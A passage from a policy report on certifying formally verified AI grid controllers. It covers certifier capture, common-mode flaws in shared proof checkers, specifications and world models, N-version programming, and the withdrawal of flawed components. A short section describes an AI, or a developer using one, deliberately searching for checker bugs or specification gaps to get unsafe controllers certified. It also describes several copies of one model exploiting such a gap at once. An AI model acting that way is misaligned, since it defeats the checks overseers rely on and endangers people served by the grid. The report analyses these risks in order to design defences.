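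Rival certifiers would do little harm if they all had to use the same approved checkers and specification. But if each certification body decided for itself whether a world model suited a particular site, developers could still look for the most lenient body. The people who approve axioms would face political pressure instead. A developer whose proof took a month to check could plausibly complain that a ban on compiled code was delaying a safer grid, and politicians might agree.

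### Do regulators delegate because they have to?

Defenders of delegation argue that it persists because regulators need the industry's knowledge. Manufacturers know their products best, and aircraft keep getting more complicated. Civil aviation authorities around the world delegate some of their work, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, yet US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. An agency that did all this work itself would need thousands of engineers, and might still understand the aircraft less well than their designers.

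The record is good evidence that delegation can work for familiar technology. It is weaker evidence about new designs, and the figure excludes the 737 MAX crashes because they happened abroad. A shortage of experts explains only part of what went wrong. If Boeing had told the FAA that a pilot took 10 seconds to do something the rules expected in four, anyone there could have understood it. The agency also had experts who objected to some of Boeing's other designs, but its managers overruled them.

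Lack of expertise mattered more at NIST, where staff deferred to the NSA because it knew far more about elliptic curves. But NIST could have refused any constants whose origin the NSA would not demonstrate, which would have taken little mathematics. An AI regulator could similarly refuse an assumption that a developer would not support with evidence, even if nobody on its staff could have built the model.

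Delegation also requires expertise, because somebody has to supervise the delegates. The House committee cites a 2015 government audit in which industry groups wanted the FAA to delegate more, while unions said the agency already had too few inspectors and engineers to supervise its existing delegates. Two years later, unions representing FAA staff warned that expecting a profit-making company always to judge its own compliance correctly "contradicts human nature". The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but they gave this warning 20 months before the first MAX crash.

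The case for relying on industry's expertise is weak for proof checkers, since a regulator could assess them with perhaps a dozen specialists. It is much stronger for world models, because grid operators and equipment makers will have to supply most of the measurements, and probably much of the modelling, whoever makes the final decision. The regulator could still decide for itself which conditions the model must cover and which failures the model may treat as independent. Those decisions would take far fewer people than building the model, and they are where a developer could save the most money.

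## Measures against capture and the evidence for them

Governments rarely run experiments on measures against capture. In the best exception, the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat let four economists change how some factories got their environmental auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

From 1996, Gujarat required many high-pollution factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for false reports. But the factories chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost about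 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors probably submitted reports without taking the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. The rest spent two years under a new one:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
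- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from better incentives rather than more honest auditors.

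Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, but the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little to fear from an honest report. A proof requirement would not have this weakness, because a controller without a certificate could not run.

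Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately, although reported pollution jumped when they began paying auditors for accuracy. They expect the changes to depend on one another. For example, without random assignment, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

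Random assignment would work well against developers who shop around for a certifier. In the earlier example of ten certifiers, it would cut the chance that an unsafe product gets approved from 65% to 10%. Repeat checks are harder to carry over from emissions auditing. Engineers can measure a chimney's emissions again within days, but they can't remeasure how often storms disable two power stations at once that quickly. A second team could only reassess the same records, and might overlook the same problems.

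Much more money would also be at stake than in Gujarat, where the best-paid auditors earned about $350 more per audit than the worst-paid. A lenient grid model could save a developer the cost of hundreds of megawatts of batteries. If a certifier gains *b* from a false report and faces a 20% chance of a repeat check that always catches it, honesty is more profitable only if being caught costs the certifier more than 5*b*. A dishonest certifier would therefore have to risk losing its licence and years of income.

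In 2015, Gujarat adopted a statewide system in which software assigns auditors at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's national rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), are less clear. One clause requires random assignment, another mentions audits assigned by a project's owner, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines.

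Illinois will let AI developers choose their own auditors. A bill in the New York State Senate would make accreditation depend partly on a verifier's ability to address conflicts of interest. Gujarat's old system also had safeguards against such conflicts, but they did not prevent widespread false reporting.

### Aviation after the 737 MAX

In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees' work face penalties. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about their designs.

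The clause most relevant to a world model covers critical systems on airliners. Except for routine tasks, the FAA may not delegate a finding about such a system until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour. Under this rule, the FAA itself would have had to examine the assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds.

The evidence on how well the act works is mixed. In February 2024 an expert panel created under it found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its FAA representatives, which reduced interference, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for example through decisions about pay.

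The FAA also took back Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual new aircraft is safe to fly. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found over eight months that production quality was comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates, and restored Boeing's full power to issue them on 20 July.

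Alternating weeks gave the FAA a useful comparison, although Boeing presumably knew whose week it was. The comparison also provides no evidence about the failures behind the MAX crashes, which occurred in the approval of the design, because the restored power covers only individual aircraft (Airways, 2026). An AI regulator could likewise alternate with a certification body on a routine job, such as confirming that the controller on the grid is the one in the proof.

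### Rating agencies and company auditors

In May 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker that would have created a neutral board with an investor majority. The board would have chosen which agency gave each new complex security its first rating. Issuers could still have bought additional ratings.

Negotiators from the House and Senate replaced the plan with a study by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which was to introduce an assignment system unless it found a better alternative. In December 2012 the SEC's staff recommended a public discussion. The SEC held one in May 2013 but never introduced the system.

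Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might take the board's choice as a government endorsement. The first objection is serious. Gujarat dealt with it by paying for accuracy, but a regulator may need years to find out whether a rating or a world model was accurate.

Company auditors have had a different reform. In 2002 Congress let companies continue to choose and pay their auditors, but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors' work. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these figures for the six largest firms:

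| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four's deficiency rate had been only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The PCAOB reported rates of 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024 for all inspected firms. Inspectors choose audits mostly by risk, so the average audit is probably better than these figures suggest. A deficient audit also doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong.

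The drop in 2025 could reflect better audits or a weaker regulator. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000. It notes that the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and that firms can challenge draft findings in private, but it describes any explanation as speculative. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions also fell in 2025, from 51 to 37.

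BDO and Grant Thornton have less political influence than the Big Four, and their inspection results also improved. This could reflect better audits or more lenient inspections of all firms, because the results depend on the inspectors as well as the auditors. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by hiding comparable sets of deliberately flawed world models in its certifiers' work every year. If the certifiers caught 80% of the flaws one year and 50% the next, their standards would probably have fallen, whatever the official inspections found.

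### Suing the certifier

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system but did not detect the fraud. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP's implants by the time French authorities stopped sales in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, so patients sued TÜV Rheinland.

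In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union, answering questions from a German patient's case, held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But they did have to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim compensation. The patient lost her case that year, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV Rheinland liable to many other women.

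A threat that takes 11 years to materialise, and depends on the country, probably has little effect on a certifier's daily work. The EU responded more directly in its 2017 medical device regulation, which requires certifiers to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years.

Under a proof requirement, liability would work best for tasks that the certifier controls. A certifier should be liable for the resulting harm if it never checked which controller was running on the grid, but not if it correctly ran an approved checker that had an unknown bug. Negligence over a world model would be hard to prove without a record of what the certifier knew.

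### Safeguards that formal proof makes possible

Besides publishing each proof so that outsiders can recheck it, the regulator should publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the controller, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. Inspectors could then check that the software running on the grid has the same fingerprint. Without this inspection, a developer could submit one product and supply another, as PIP did.

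Rewards for soundness bugs would make it harder for a regulator to ignore a faulty checker. Claims would need little judging, because a file that makes the approved checker accept a proof of False is enough to show the bug exists. A dishonest developer that could save $100 million by using the bug wouldn't report it for a $100,000 reward, but outsiders with no controller to certify might. If 19 outside teams and one dishonest developer were equally likely to find a bug first, the developer would have a 5% chance of doing so. The regulator would have to exclude the checker's own developers from the rewards, or they could profit from planting bugs.

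The regulator could also pay rival teams to look for flaws in a specification. Each team would try to design a controller that meets the specification in the approved world model but does something clearly unsafe, such as cutting off power to a hospital. People would have to judge the results, so a captured panel could dismiss good findings. Competing developers would have reason to attack an assumption that helped only one of them, but little reason to attack one that saved them all money. Hospitals, insurers and others who would suffer in a blackout should therefore choose some of the teams.

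A public register of axioms and assumptions would deal with this kind of industry-wide leniency more directly. It would have to cover more than Lean's list of axioms, because the assumption that power stations fail independently would probably be part of the world model's definition, which that list leaves out. For each such assumption, the register should list who proposed it, the evidence for it, and how the proved failure rate would change without it. Reviewers would then see that joint failures of the grid's two largest stations rise tenfold without the independence assumption, and would know to examine it.

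Publication is not enough if the regulator can ignore the objections it receives. NIST kept Dual_EC in its standard for years after cryptographers publicly warned about it. An AI regulator should have to answer every documented objection by a deadline.

| Measure | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment and central pay | Choosing a lenient certifier | Leniency shared by all certifiers, and political pressure |
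| Published proofs and checkers | Certifying a proof that an approved checker rejects | A weak specification or a false world model |
| Rewards for soundness bugs | Ignoring or concealing a faulty checker | Bugs worth more to a developer than the reward |
| Rival teams | Leaving a convenient gap in a specification | Biased judges, and gaps that nobody finds |
| Public register | Hiding a convenient assumption | Evidence that a developer keeps secret |

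A register would have listed the four-second response time, but outsiders could not have known that a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds. A disclosure duty like the one in the 2020 aviation act would help with that gap.

### What the safeguards cost

Random assignment needs several competent bodies, and few people can assess a grid model. If only three bodies existed, each would meet the same developers repeatedly. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That would suit grid models, but it would also give certifiers and developers more time to become friendly. Foreign certifiers could enlarge the pool if governments let them see the data.

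The regulator could protect trade secrets and the network by publishing only the specification and the general assumptions, and letting several independent bodies examine the sensitive data under confidentiality rules. The drawback is that fewer people would be able to find mistakes.

Cryptography may reduce this conflict. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a secret file passes a test without revealing the file. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh built zkPi, which does this for Lean proofs, although the first version could handle only a minority of the theorems in Mathlib. With a more capable version, a developer could keep its controller and proof secret while the public confirmed that the checker had accepted them. The public would still need to see the world model to judge it.

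Unlimited liability could drive certifiers out of business or discourage new ones from starting. It also deters carelessness less than it seems to, because a certifier with $50 million in assets cannot pay for a $2 billion blackout. Compulsory insurance with a cap would provide some compensation, and insurers might charge careless certifiers more.

Europe had about 80 notified bodies to certify medical devices in the early 2010s, but only about 20 had qualified under the new regulation when it took effect in May 2021. Stricter entry rules probably explain most of the decline. Manufacturers often waited more than a year for certificates, and in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines to keep existing devices on the market. Under a proof requirement, a similar shortage of certifiers would keep even safe controllers off the grid, and the regulator would face strong pressure to lower its standards.

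## How one flaw reaches every certified system

Random audits, published proofs and rival teams would catch some, but not all, of the flaws in a proof checker, specification or world model. The more systems share a component, the more damage a surviving flaw in it can do. In a common-mode failure, one shared cause makes several systems fail at once. A regulator that approves a single set of components for a whole country saves a lot of work but exposes every certified system to the same flaws.

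### What each kind of flaw does

Suppose 1,000 AI controllers run grids, local networks and large batteries, and all rely on the same checker, specification and world model.

A soundness bug in the checker probably invalidates very few honest proofs, since most of the Lean bugs of 2026 needed contrived inputs. The danger is that a developer, or an AI working for one, uses the bug to certify a controller that has no valid proof. If two developers out of 1,000 did this, the other 998 controllers would be as safe as before, but nobody could tell which ones they were without checking the proofs again.

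When the flaw is a gap in the specification, every proof is still valid. If the specification omits hospitals, all 1,000 controllers are allowed to cut off hospitals whenever electricity runs short. Not all of them will, but developers compete on cost. If cutting off hospitals lets a grid run with fewer batteries, many developers could independently choose that design.

An error in the world model does no harm until the conditions it affects occur. Suppose the model underestimates the damage from ice storms. If each region has an ice storm on 1% of days, independently of the others, about 10 of the 1,000 controllers face one on an average day. If the model gets heatwaves wrong instead, a single heatwave could cause hundreds of controllers to fail in one afternoon, when neighbouring grids have no spare power to send.

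### The same average, a different worst case

Suppose first that the 1,000 systems share nothing, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal flaw. On average one system fails, and the actual number is usually close to that. There is a 37% chance that none fails, a 37% chance that exactly one does, and only about a 0.4% chance that five or more do. The chance that all 1,000 fail is 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰.

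Now suppose the only possible flaw is in a component that all 1,000 systems share, and the chance of that flaw is again 1 in 1,000. The average number of failures is still one (1,000 × 1/1,000), but there is now a 1 in 1,000 chance that every system fails, and otherwise none do.

A thousand simultaneous grid failures would probably cost far more than a thousand separate ones, because a single failed grid can borrow power, repair crews and spare equipment from its neighbours. If each failure instead cost $10 million regardless of the others, the expected cost would be the same in both cases, and a regulator might see no reason to prefer one.

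The one advantage of sharing is that if the flaw causes a failure in one place first, everyone else learns about it from that failure, and one repair can protect them all. With 1,000 unrelated flaws, operators would learn very little from each other's failures.

The chance of at least one shared flaw also grows with the number of components. If the law covered 30 kinds of infrastructure, each with its own world model, and each model had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal error, there would be about a 3% chance that at least one whole industry was exposed.

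### Two checkers and the beta-factor model

A regulator could require two checkers to accept every proof. If each checker wrongly accepts one proof in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both wrongly accept a given proof with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

Reliability engineers distrust this multiplication, and since 1975 many have corrected it with the beta-factor model. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model assumes that a fraction *b* of each component's failures has a cause that disables all the components together, while the rest are independent. If each checker is wrong with probability *p*, then

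P(both wrong) = bp + ((1 − b)p)².

With p = 10⁻⁴ and b = 0.1, the first term is 10⁻⁵ and the second is less than 10⁻⁸. The two checkers are therefore wrong together about 10⁻⁵ of the time, a thousand times as often as if their errors were independent. A third checker would make almost no difference, because in this model a shared cause makes every checker fail. The regulator would have to reduce *p* or *b* instead.

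Nobody has measured *b* for proof checkers. IEC 61508 offers a checklist of 37 questions that gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the logic in a safety system and from 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out the system's commands. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to software in control systems. Two identical copies of a checker have a *b* of 1 for software bugs because both run the same code, so running Lean's kernel on two computers guards against a faulty processor but not against a bug in the kernel.

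Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause of failure into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever lets the root cause affect several components. When lean4lean inherited a bug from Lean's official kernel, the root cause was a missing check and the coupling factor was copied code. Writing a checker from scratch removes that coupling factor, but programmers may still make the same mistakes without copying each other.

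### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Its early advocates assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

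Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

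Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but sometimes gives a different result when a computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved programs from both universities.

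Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that the programmers were students following a "casual programming process", that 200 tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published. One of their programmers had more than ten years of professional experience, yet made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none. A later NASA study of 20 programs, conducted by a team that included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently.

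The objection about size is partly valid, because programs of a few hundred lines may not represent large systems. Knight and Leveson agree that their result might not extend to other programs. But a proof checker can be only a few thousand lines long, so the experiment is more relevant to checkers than to most modern software.

The experiment also shows that redundancy helped. The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average group would have failed on about one. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that these are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

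AI makes it easy to produce extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the earlier experiment with AI systems as the programmers, producing 48 programs in three languages. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected from independent failures, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

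### Why hard cases defeat separate teams

A regulator might hope to avoid the problem by keeping the teams strictly apart. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a model that explains why this is not enough. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two separate teams both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that might turn up gives

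P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. The first term is the answer under independence. The second is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise.

Suppose one proof in 1,000 uses a difficult feature, such as data types nested inside one another, and each team has a 10% chance of writing a checker that handles it wrongly. Every team handles the other 999 proofs correctly. On average, one team's checker is then wrong about one proof in 10,000. The probability that two teams' checkers are both wrong about the same proof is 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 10⁻⁵. The beta-factor model with b = 0.1 gives the same result, even though the teams never copied or spoke to each other. If one checker fails, the proof was probably hard, so the other checker is more likely to have failed too.

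In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, A and B, and so find different inputs difficult:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. If method A led to mistakes only with nested data types and method B only with very large numbers, a checker built with A and one built with B could both fail only on a proof that combined the two features. The pair would do better on ordinary proofs than independence predicts.

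This is a reason to require different methods, not just separate teams. For instance, a kernel with a different runtime and number library would have escaped two of Lean's August 2026 faults. However, Littlewood and colleagues say nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also warn that a different method can be so much worse that the mixed pair fails more often than two programs written with the better method.

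### A flaw behind about 80 certifications

A flaw in a shared, certified component has already affected security chips, which store secret keys in identity cards, login tokens and many computers. Common Criteria, the scheme for which France wrote its rules on Coq, reserves its toughest evaluations for these chips. In September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described the flaw, which was in the cryptographic library that the German manufacturer Infineon supplied with its chips. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level evaluations.

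To sign a message, the chip picked a fresh secret number and performed a calculation called modular inversion on it, which took more or less time depending on the numbers involved. An attacker who held a probe near the chip for a few minutes could work out the secret number from the chip's electromagnetic signals, then calculate the permanent key and clone the device. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a popular login token, and concluded that every Infineon security chip running the library was vulnerable.

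If each of the 80 evaluations had independently had a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all of them missing it would have been about 1 in 4,600. So either each evaluation had a much smaller chance, or the evaluators shared blind spots or relied on earlier results. In any of these cases, the certificates gave much less reason to trust the library than their number suggested. Proof checkers could have the same problem if each certification body counts previous approvals as evidence for its own.

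Some products can remain safe despite a flaw in a shared component. The attack needs physical access, expensive equipment and considerable skill, and Roche advised people to keep using their tokens. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that some German identity cards contain affected chips, but that the card's online function was not vulnerable. Other certified products apparently had the flaw, and heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that they needed updated software and a new certification.

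### An AI that looks for flaws

The probabilities for two checkers rest on the assumption that proofs arrive more or less at random, so a flaw that few proofs trigger hardly affects the result. This assumption is reasonable for many errors in a world model, because events such as storms occur regardless of where the grid is weak. It fails for a checker that an AI is trying to fool, because the AI can search for the flaw.

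Based on Knight and Leveson's data, an ordinary user would make about 500,000 attempts, on average, before encountering an input that makes eight of the 27 programs fail. But an attacker who could test a million inputs would probably find one and could then use it every time.

Against such an attacker, what matters is the chance that at least one file can fool both checkers. If an AI has an independent 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each checker, it has a 1% chance of finding one in both, which is a million times the 10⁻⁸ calculated for random errors. As with the false Collatz proof, the two flaws don't have to be related. Combining flaws won't always work, since one checker may reject the step that fools the other.

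Sharing a checker also makes its flaws more valuable to attackers. A criminal group or a hostile state could justify spending far more to find a bug in a checker that 1,000 systems depend on than to find one that can help certify only one company's controller. Copies of one AI model might also run many of the controllers. If one copy found a gap in the specification, the others could probably find it too or learn of it, and they could all exploit it at the same moment, whereas accidental failures would probably be spread over time.

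### One strong checker or several weaker ones

A regulator that relies on one checker can also concentrate its experts, rewards and AI models on looking for flaws in it. Suppose this testing leaves a dishonest developer with a 2% chance of finding a usable flaw in that checker, compared with 10% for each of three less thoroughly tested checkers. The table shows the developer's chance of getting a false proof accepted, assuming it can always combine the flaws it finds.

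| Arrangement | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One well-tested checker | 2% |
| Three weaker checkers, and the developer chooses one | 27% |
| Three weaker checkers, all must accept, no shared flaws | 0.1% |
| Three weaker checkers, all must accept, 30% of flaws shared | 3% |
| The well-tested checker and one weaker checker, both must accept | 0.2% without shared flaws, at most 2% with them |

Letting developers choose among the three checkers would limit an accidental bug to the users of one checker, but dishonest developers could look for a flaw to exploit in any of the three. Requiring all three to accept a proof is safer than using the well-tested checker alone only if they share fewer than about a fifth of their flaws. Requiring both the well-tested checker and a weaker one to accept is safer than either choice in one respect, because the extra checker can reject a false proof but can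 never cause one to pass.

There are reasonable objections to adding checkers. Littlewood and colleagues say it is uncertain whether, on a limited budget, several versions are better than one that receives all the effort. Airbus used differently written programs in its flight controls. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping software teams apart would have restricted their conversations with systems engineers, which Boeing considered an important defence against errors in the requirements. Extra checkers can also fail to accept valid proofs. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, nanoda accepts none of the test proofs it should reject, but fails to accept two valid ones.

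The regulator needs a rule for what happens when proof checkers disagree. When the two programs in a Swedish railway control system disagreed, the signals turned red. For a new grid controller, the equivalent would be withholding its certificate until somebody finds out why the checkers disagree. *Hardening rollups with multi-proofs*, a set of slides about blockchain software, suggests using two provers built very differently and letting people decide only when the provers conflict. It also proposes switching off any prover that accepts two contradictory results.

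It is probably best to require every proof to pass one checker that people have tried hard to break and at least one other with a different design, programming language and number library. Checkers for the same logic would still share any flaw in that logic. A checker for a different logic would avoid this, but somebody would have to translate the proofs, and an error in translating the theorem could leave the second checker checking a proof of a different theorem.

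### Diversity when everyone must obey one law

Specifications allow less diversity, because the law has to mean the same thing for every developer. But a regulator can use several formal versions of the same law and require a proof that the controller satisfies all of them. A hospital exception missing from one version would do no harm as long as another version contained it.

The versions of the specification need different authors as well as different notation. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which one person wrote specifications in three languages, and they call the independence of those specifications "syntactic only". Different authors may still misread the same clause. Ron and colleagues traced many of the failures their AI programmers shared to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification they all worked from. If the versions contradict each other, the regulator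 has to settle what the law requires.

The law could also regulate the same harm in more than one way. One clause might limit how far the frequency may fall, and another how long any hospital may lose power. If the first clause were flawed, the second could still rule out some of the dangerous controllers that the first allowed. Local authorities could add stricter conditions for their own areas, so a gap in the national specification would not exist everywhere. Each added requirement makes the proof harder, and too many could leave no practical controller that meets them all.

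World models allow more diversity, since two teams can describe the same grid differently without changing the law. The regulator can then require a proof in both world models. But the teams would probably share some data and might use similar AI systems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect correlation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI models' errors became more similar as their abilities improved. At least one of the grid models should therefore come mainly from engineers working with their own measurements.

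Physical backups can protect the grid from an error that both models share. Engineers use the term functional diversity for separate devices that do the same job by different means, such as one that reacts to frequency and another to voltage. Even these devices can fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Rausand and Lundteigen's list of coupling factors includes shared location, procedures and maintenance staff. An inspector could check each controller and its backup against that list, and might find that both depend on one sensor cable or one repair crew.

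## Withdrawing a faulty component and rechecking what it certified

When someone finds a flaw in an approved component, the regulator must decide what happens to the running systems that rely on it. It can stop issuing new certificates that rely on the component, which delays a few developers. It can also suspend existing certificates, which might shut down 1,000 AI controllers at once.

### From report to restoration

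A withdrawal has roughly eight steps:

1. Whoever finds the flaw reports it, privately if possible.
2. The regulator assesses how serious it is, which versions have it and which certificates depend on them.
3. The regulator warns developers, operators and foreign regulators.
4. It suspends the component and, if the danger justifies it, the certificates.
5. The component's maintainers repair it.
6. The regulator requalifies the repaired version.
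7. Developers or the regulator recheck every system that relied on the old version.
8. The regulator restores the certificates of systems that pass and revokes the others.

The reporting of Lean's July 2026 kernel bug and the warnings about it both went badly. The false Collatz proof was public for three days before anyone identified the bug, so others could have copied the method. On 2 August, the security researcher Brossard (2026) pointed out in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that Lean had no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Brossard also wrote that no stable release contained the fix, although Lean (2026) dates a repaired release to 28 July. A regulator should therefore publish its own list of safe versions.

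### How the work differs by component

Brossard advised organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs on the repaired kernel. A computer can do this without the developers' help, because neither the theorem nor the proof has changed. Con-leche checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds. If each of 1,000 proofs took that long, one computer would finish in about 28 hours. The regulator could start before the repair was ready by using another approved checker without the bug. The regulator would need to have kept the exported proofs, since the original source may not compile with a newer version of Lean.

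A controller may be safe even if its proof fails the recheck. The repaired kernel may wrongly reject a valid proof, or an honest developer may have made a mistake that the old kernel missed. In either case, the regulator could give the developer a short deadline to submit a new proof. If the proof file contains a deliberate exploit, the controller should stop operating immediately.

A flaw in the specification takes longer to fix. Suppose the grid specification S omitted hospitals, and the regulator adds a clause T that forbids cutting power to a hospital for more than a minute. The old proof still establishes S, so each developer only has to prove T. Some will fail because their controllers do cut power to hospitals for longer than that, and those developers will have to change their designs or buy more batteries.

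When a world model is corrected, an old proof still holds if it covers every pattern of behaviour that the original model allows and the corrected model allows no new ones. But the dangerous errors are omissions, such as a cause of failure that two power stations share. The corrected model then allows behaviour that the old proof did not cover, so every developer needs a new proof, and for some designs none will exist.

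### The ROCA flaw

The best-documented withdrawal of a certified component began in 2017 with a flaw called ROCA. It affected RSA keys, a common type of encryption key built from two secret prime numbers. The public part of the key contains their product, and the key is secure because nobody can feasibly recover the primes from it. A certified library on Infineon's chips chose primes of the form

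P = kM + (65537ᵃ mod M),

where M is a fixed number and only k and a vary. This left far fewer primes to choose from. Švenda (2025), in *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited*, estimates that a properly random 2,048-bit key would take more than 6 quadrillion processor-years to break, and one of Infineon's only 140. An attacker who rented 1,680 processors could do that in a month.

About 800,000 identity cards had the flaw in Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people. Former president Toomas Hendrik Ilves claims that Infineon knew about it by February 2017 and that neither Infineon nor Gemalto, which made the cards, told Estonia (IT Pro, *Ex-Estonian president*). On 20 June an Austrian health provider alerted all EU governments in a memo that named two other products. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) explains that the memo was not enough for Estonia to realise its own cards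 were vulnerable.

Švenda's research group and its collaborators told Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) of the flaw on 30 August. RIA announced a possible vulnerability on 5 September, and CERT-EU, the EU's computer emergency team, published its advisory, *RSA Key Generation Prone to Factorization Attack* (2017), on 17 October. If Ilves is right that Infineon learned of the flaw in February, the advisory came about eight months later.

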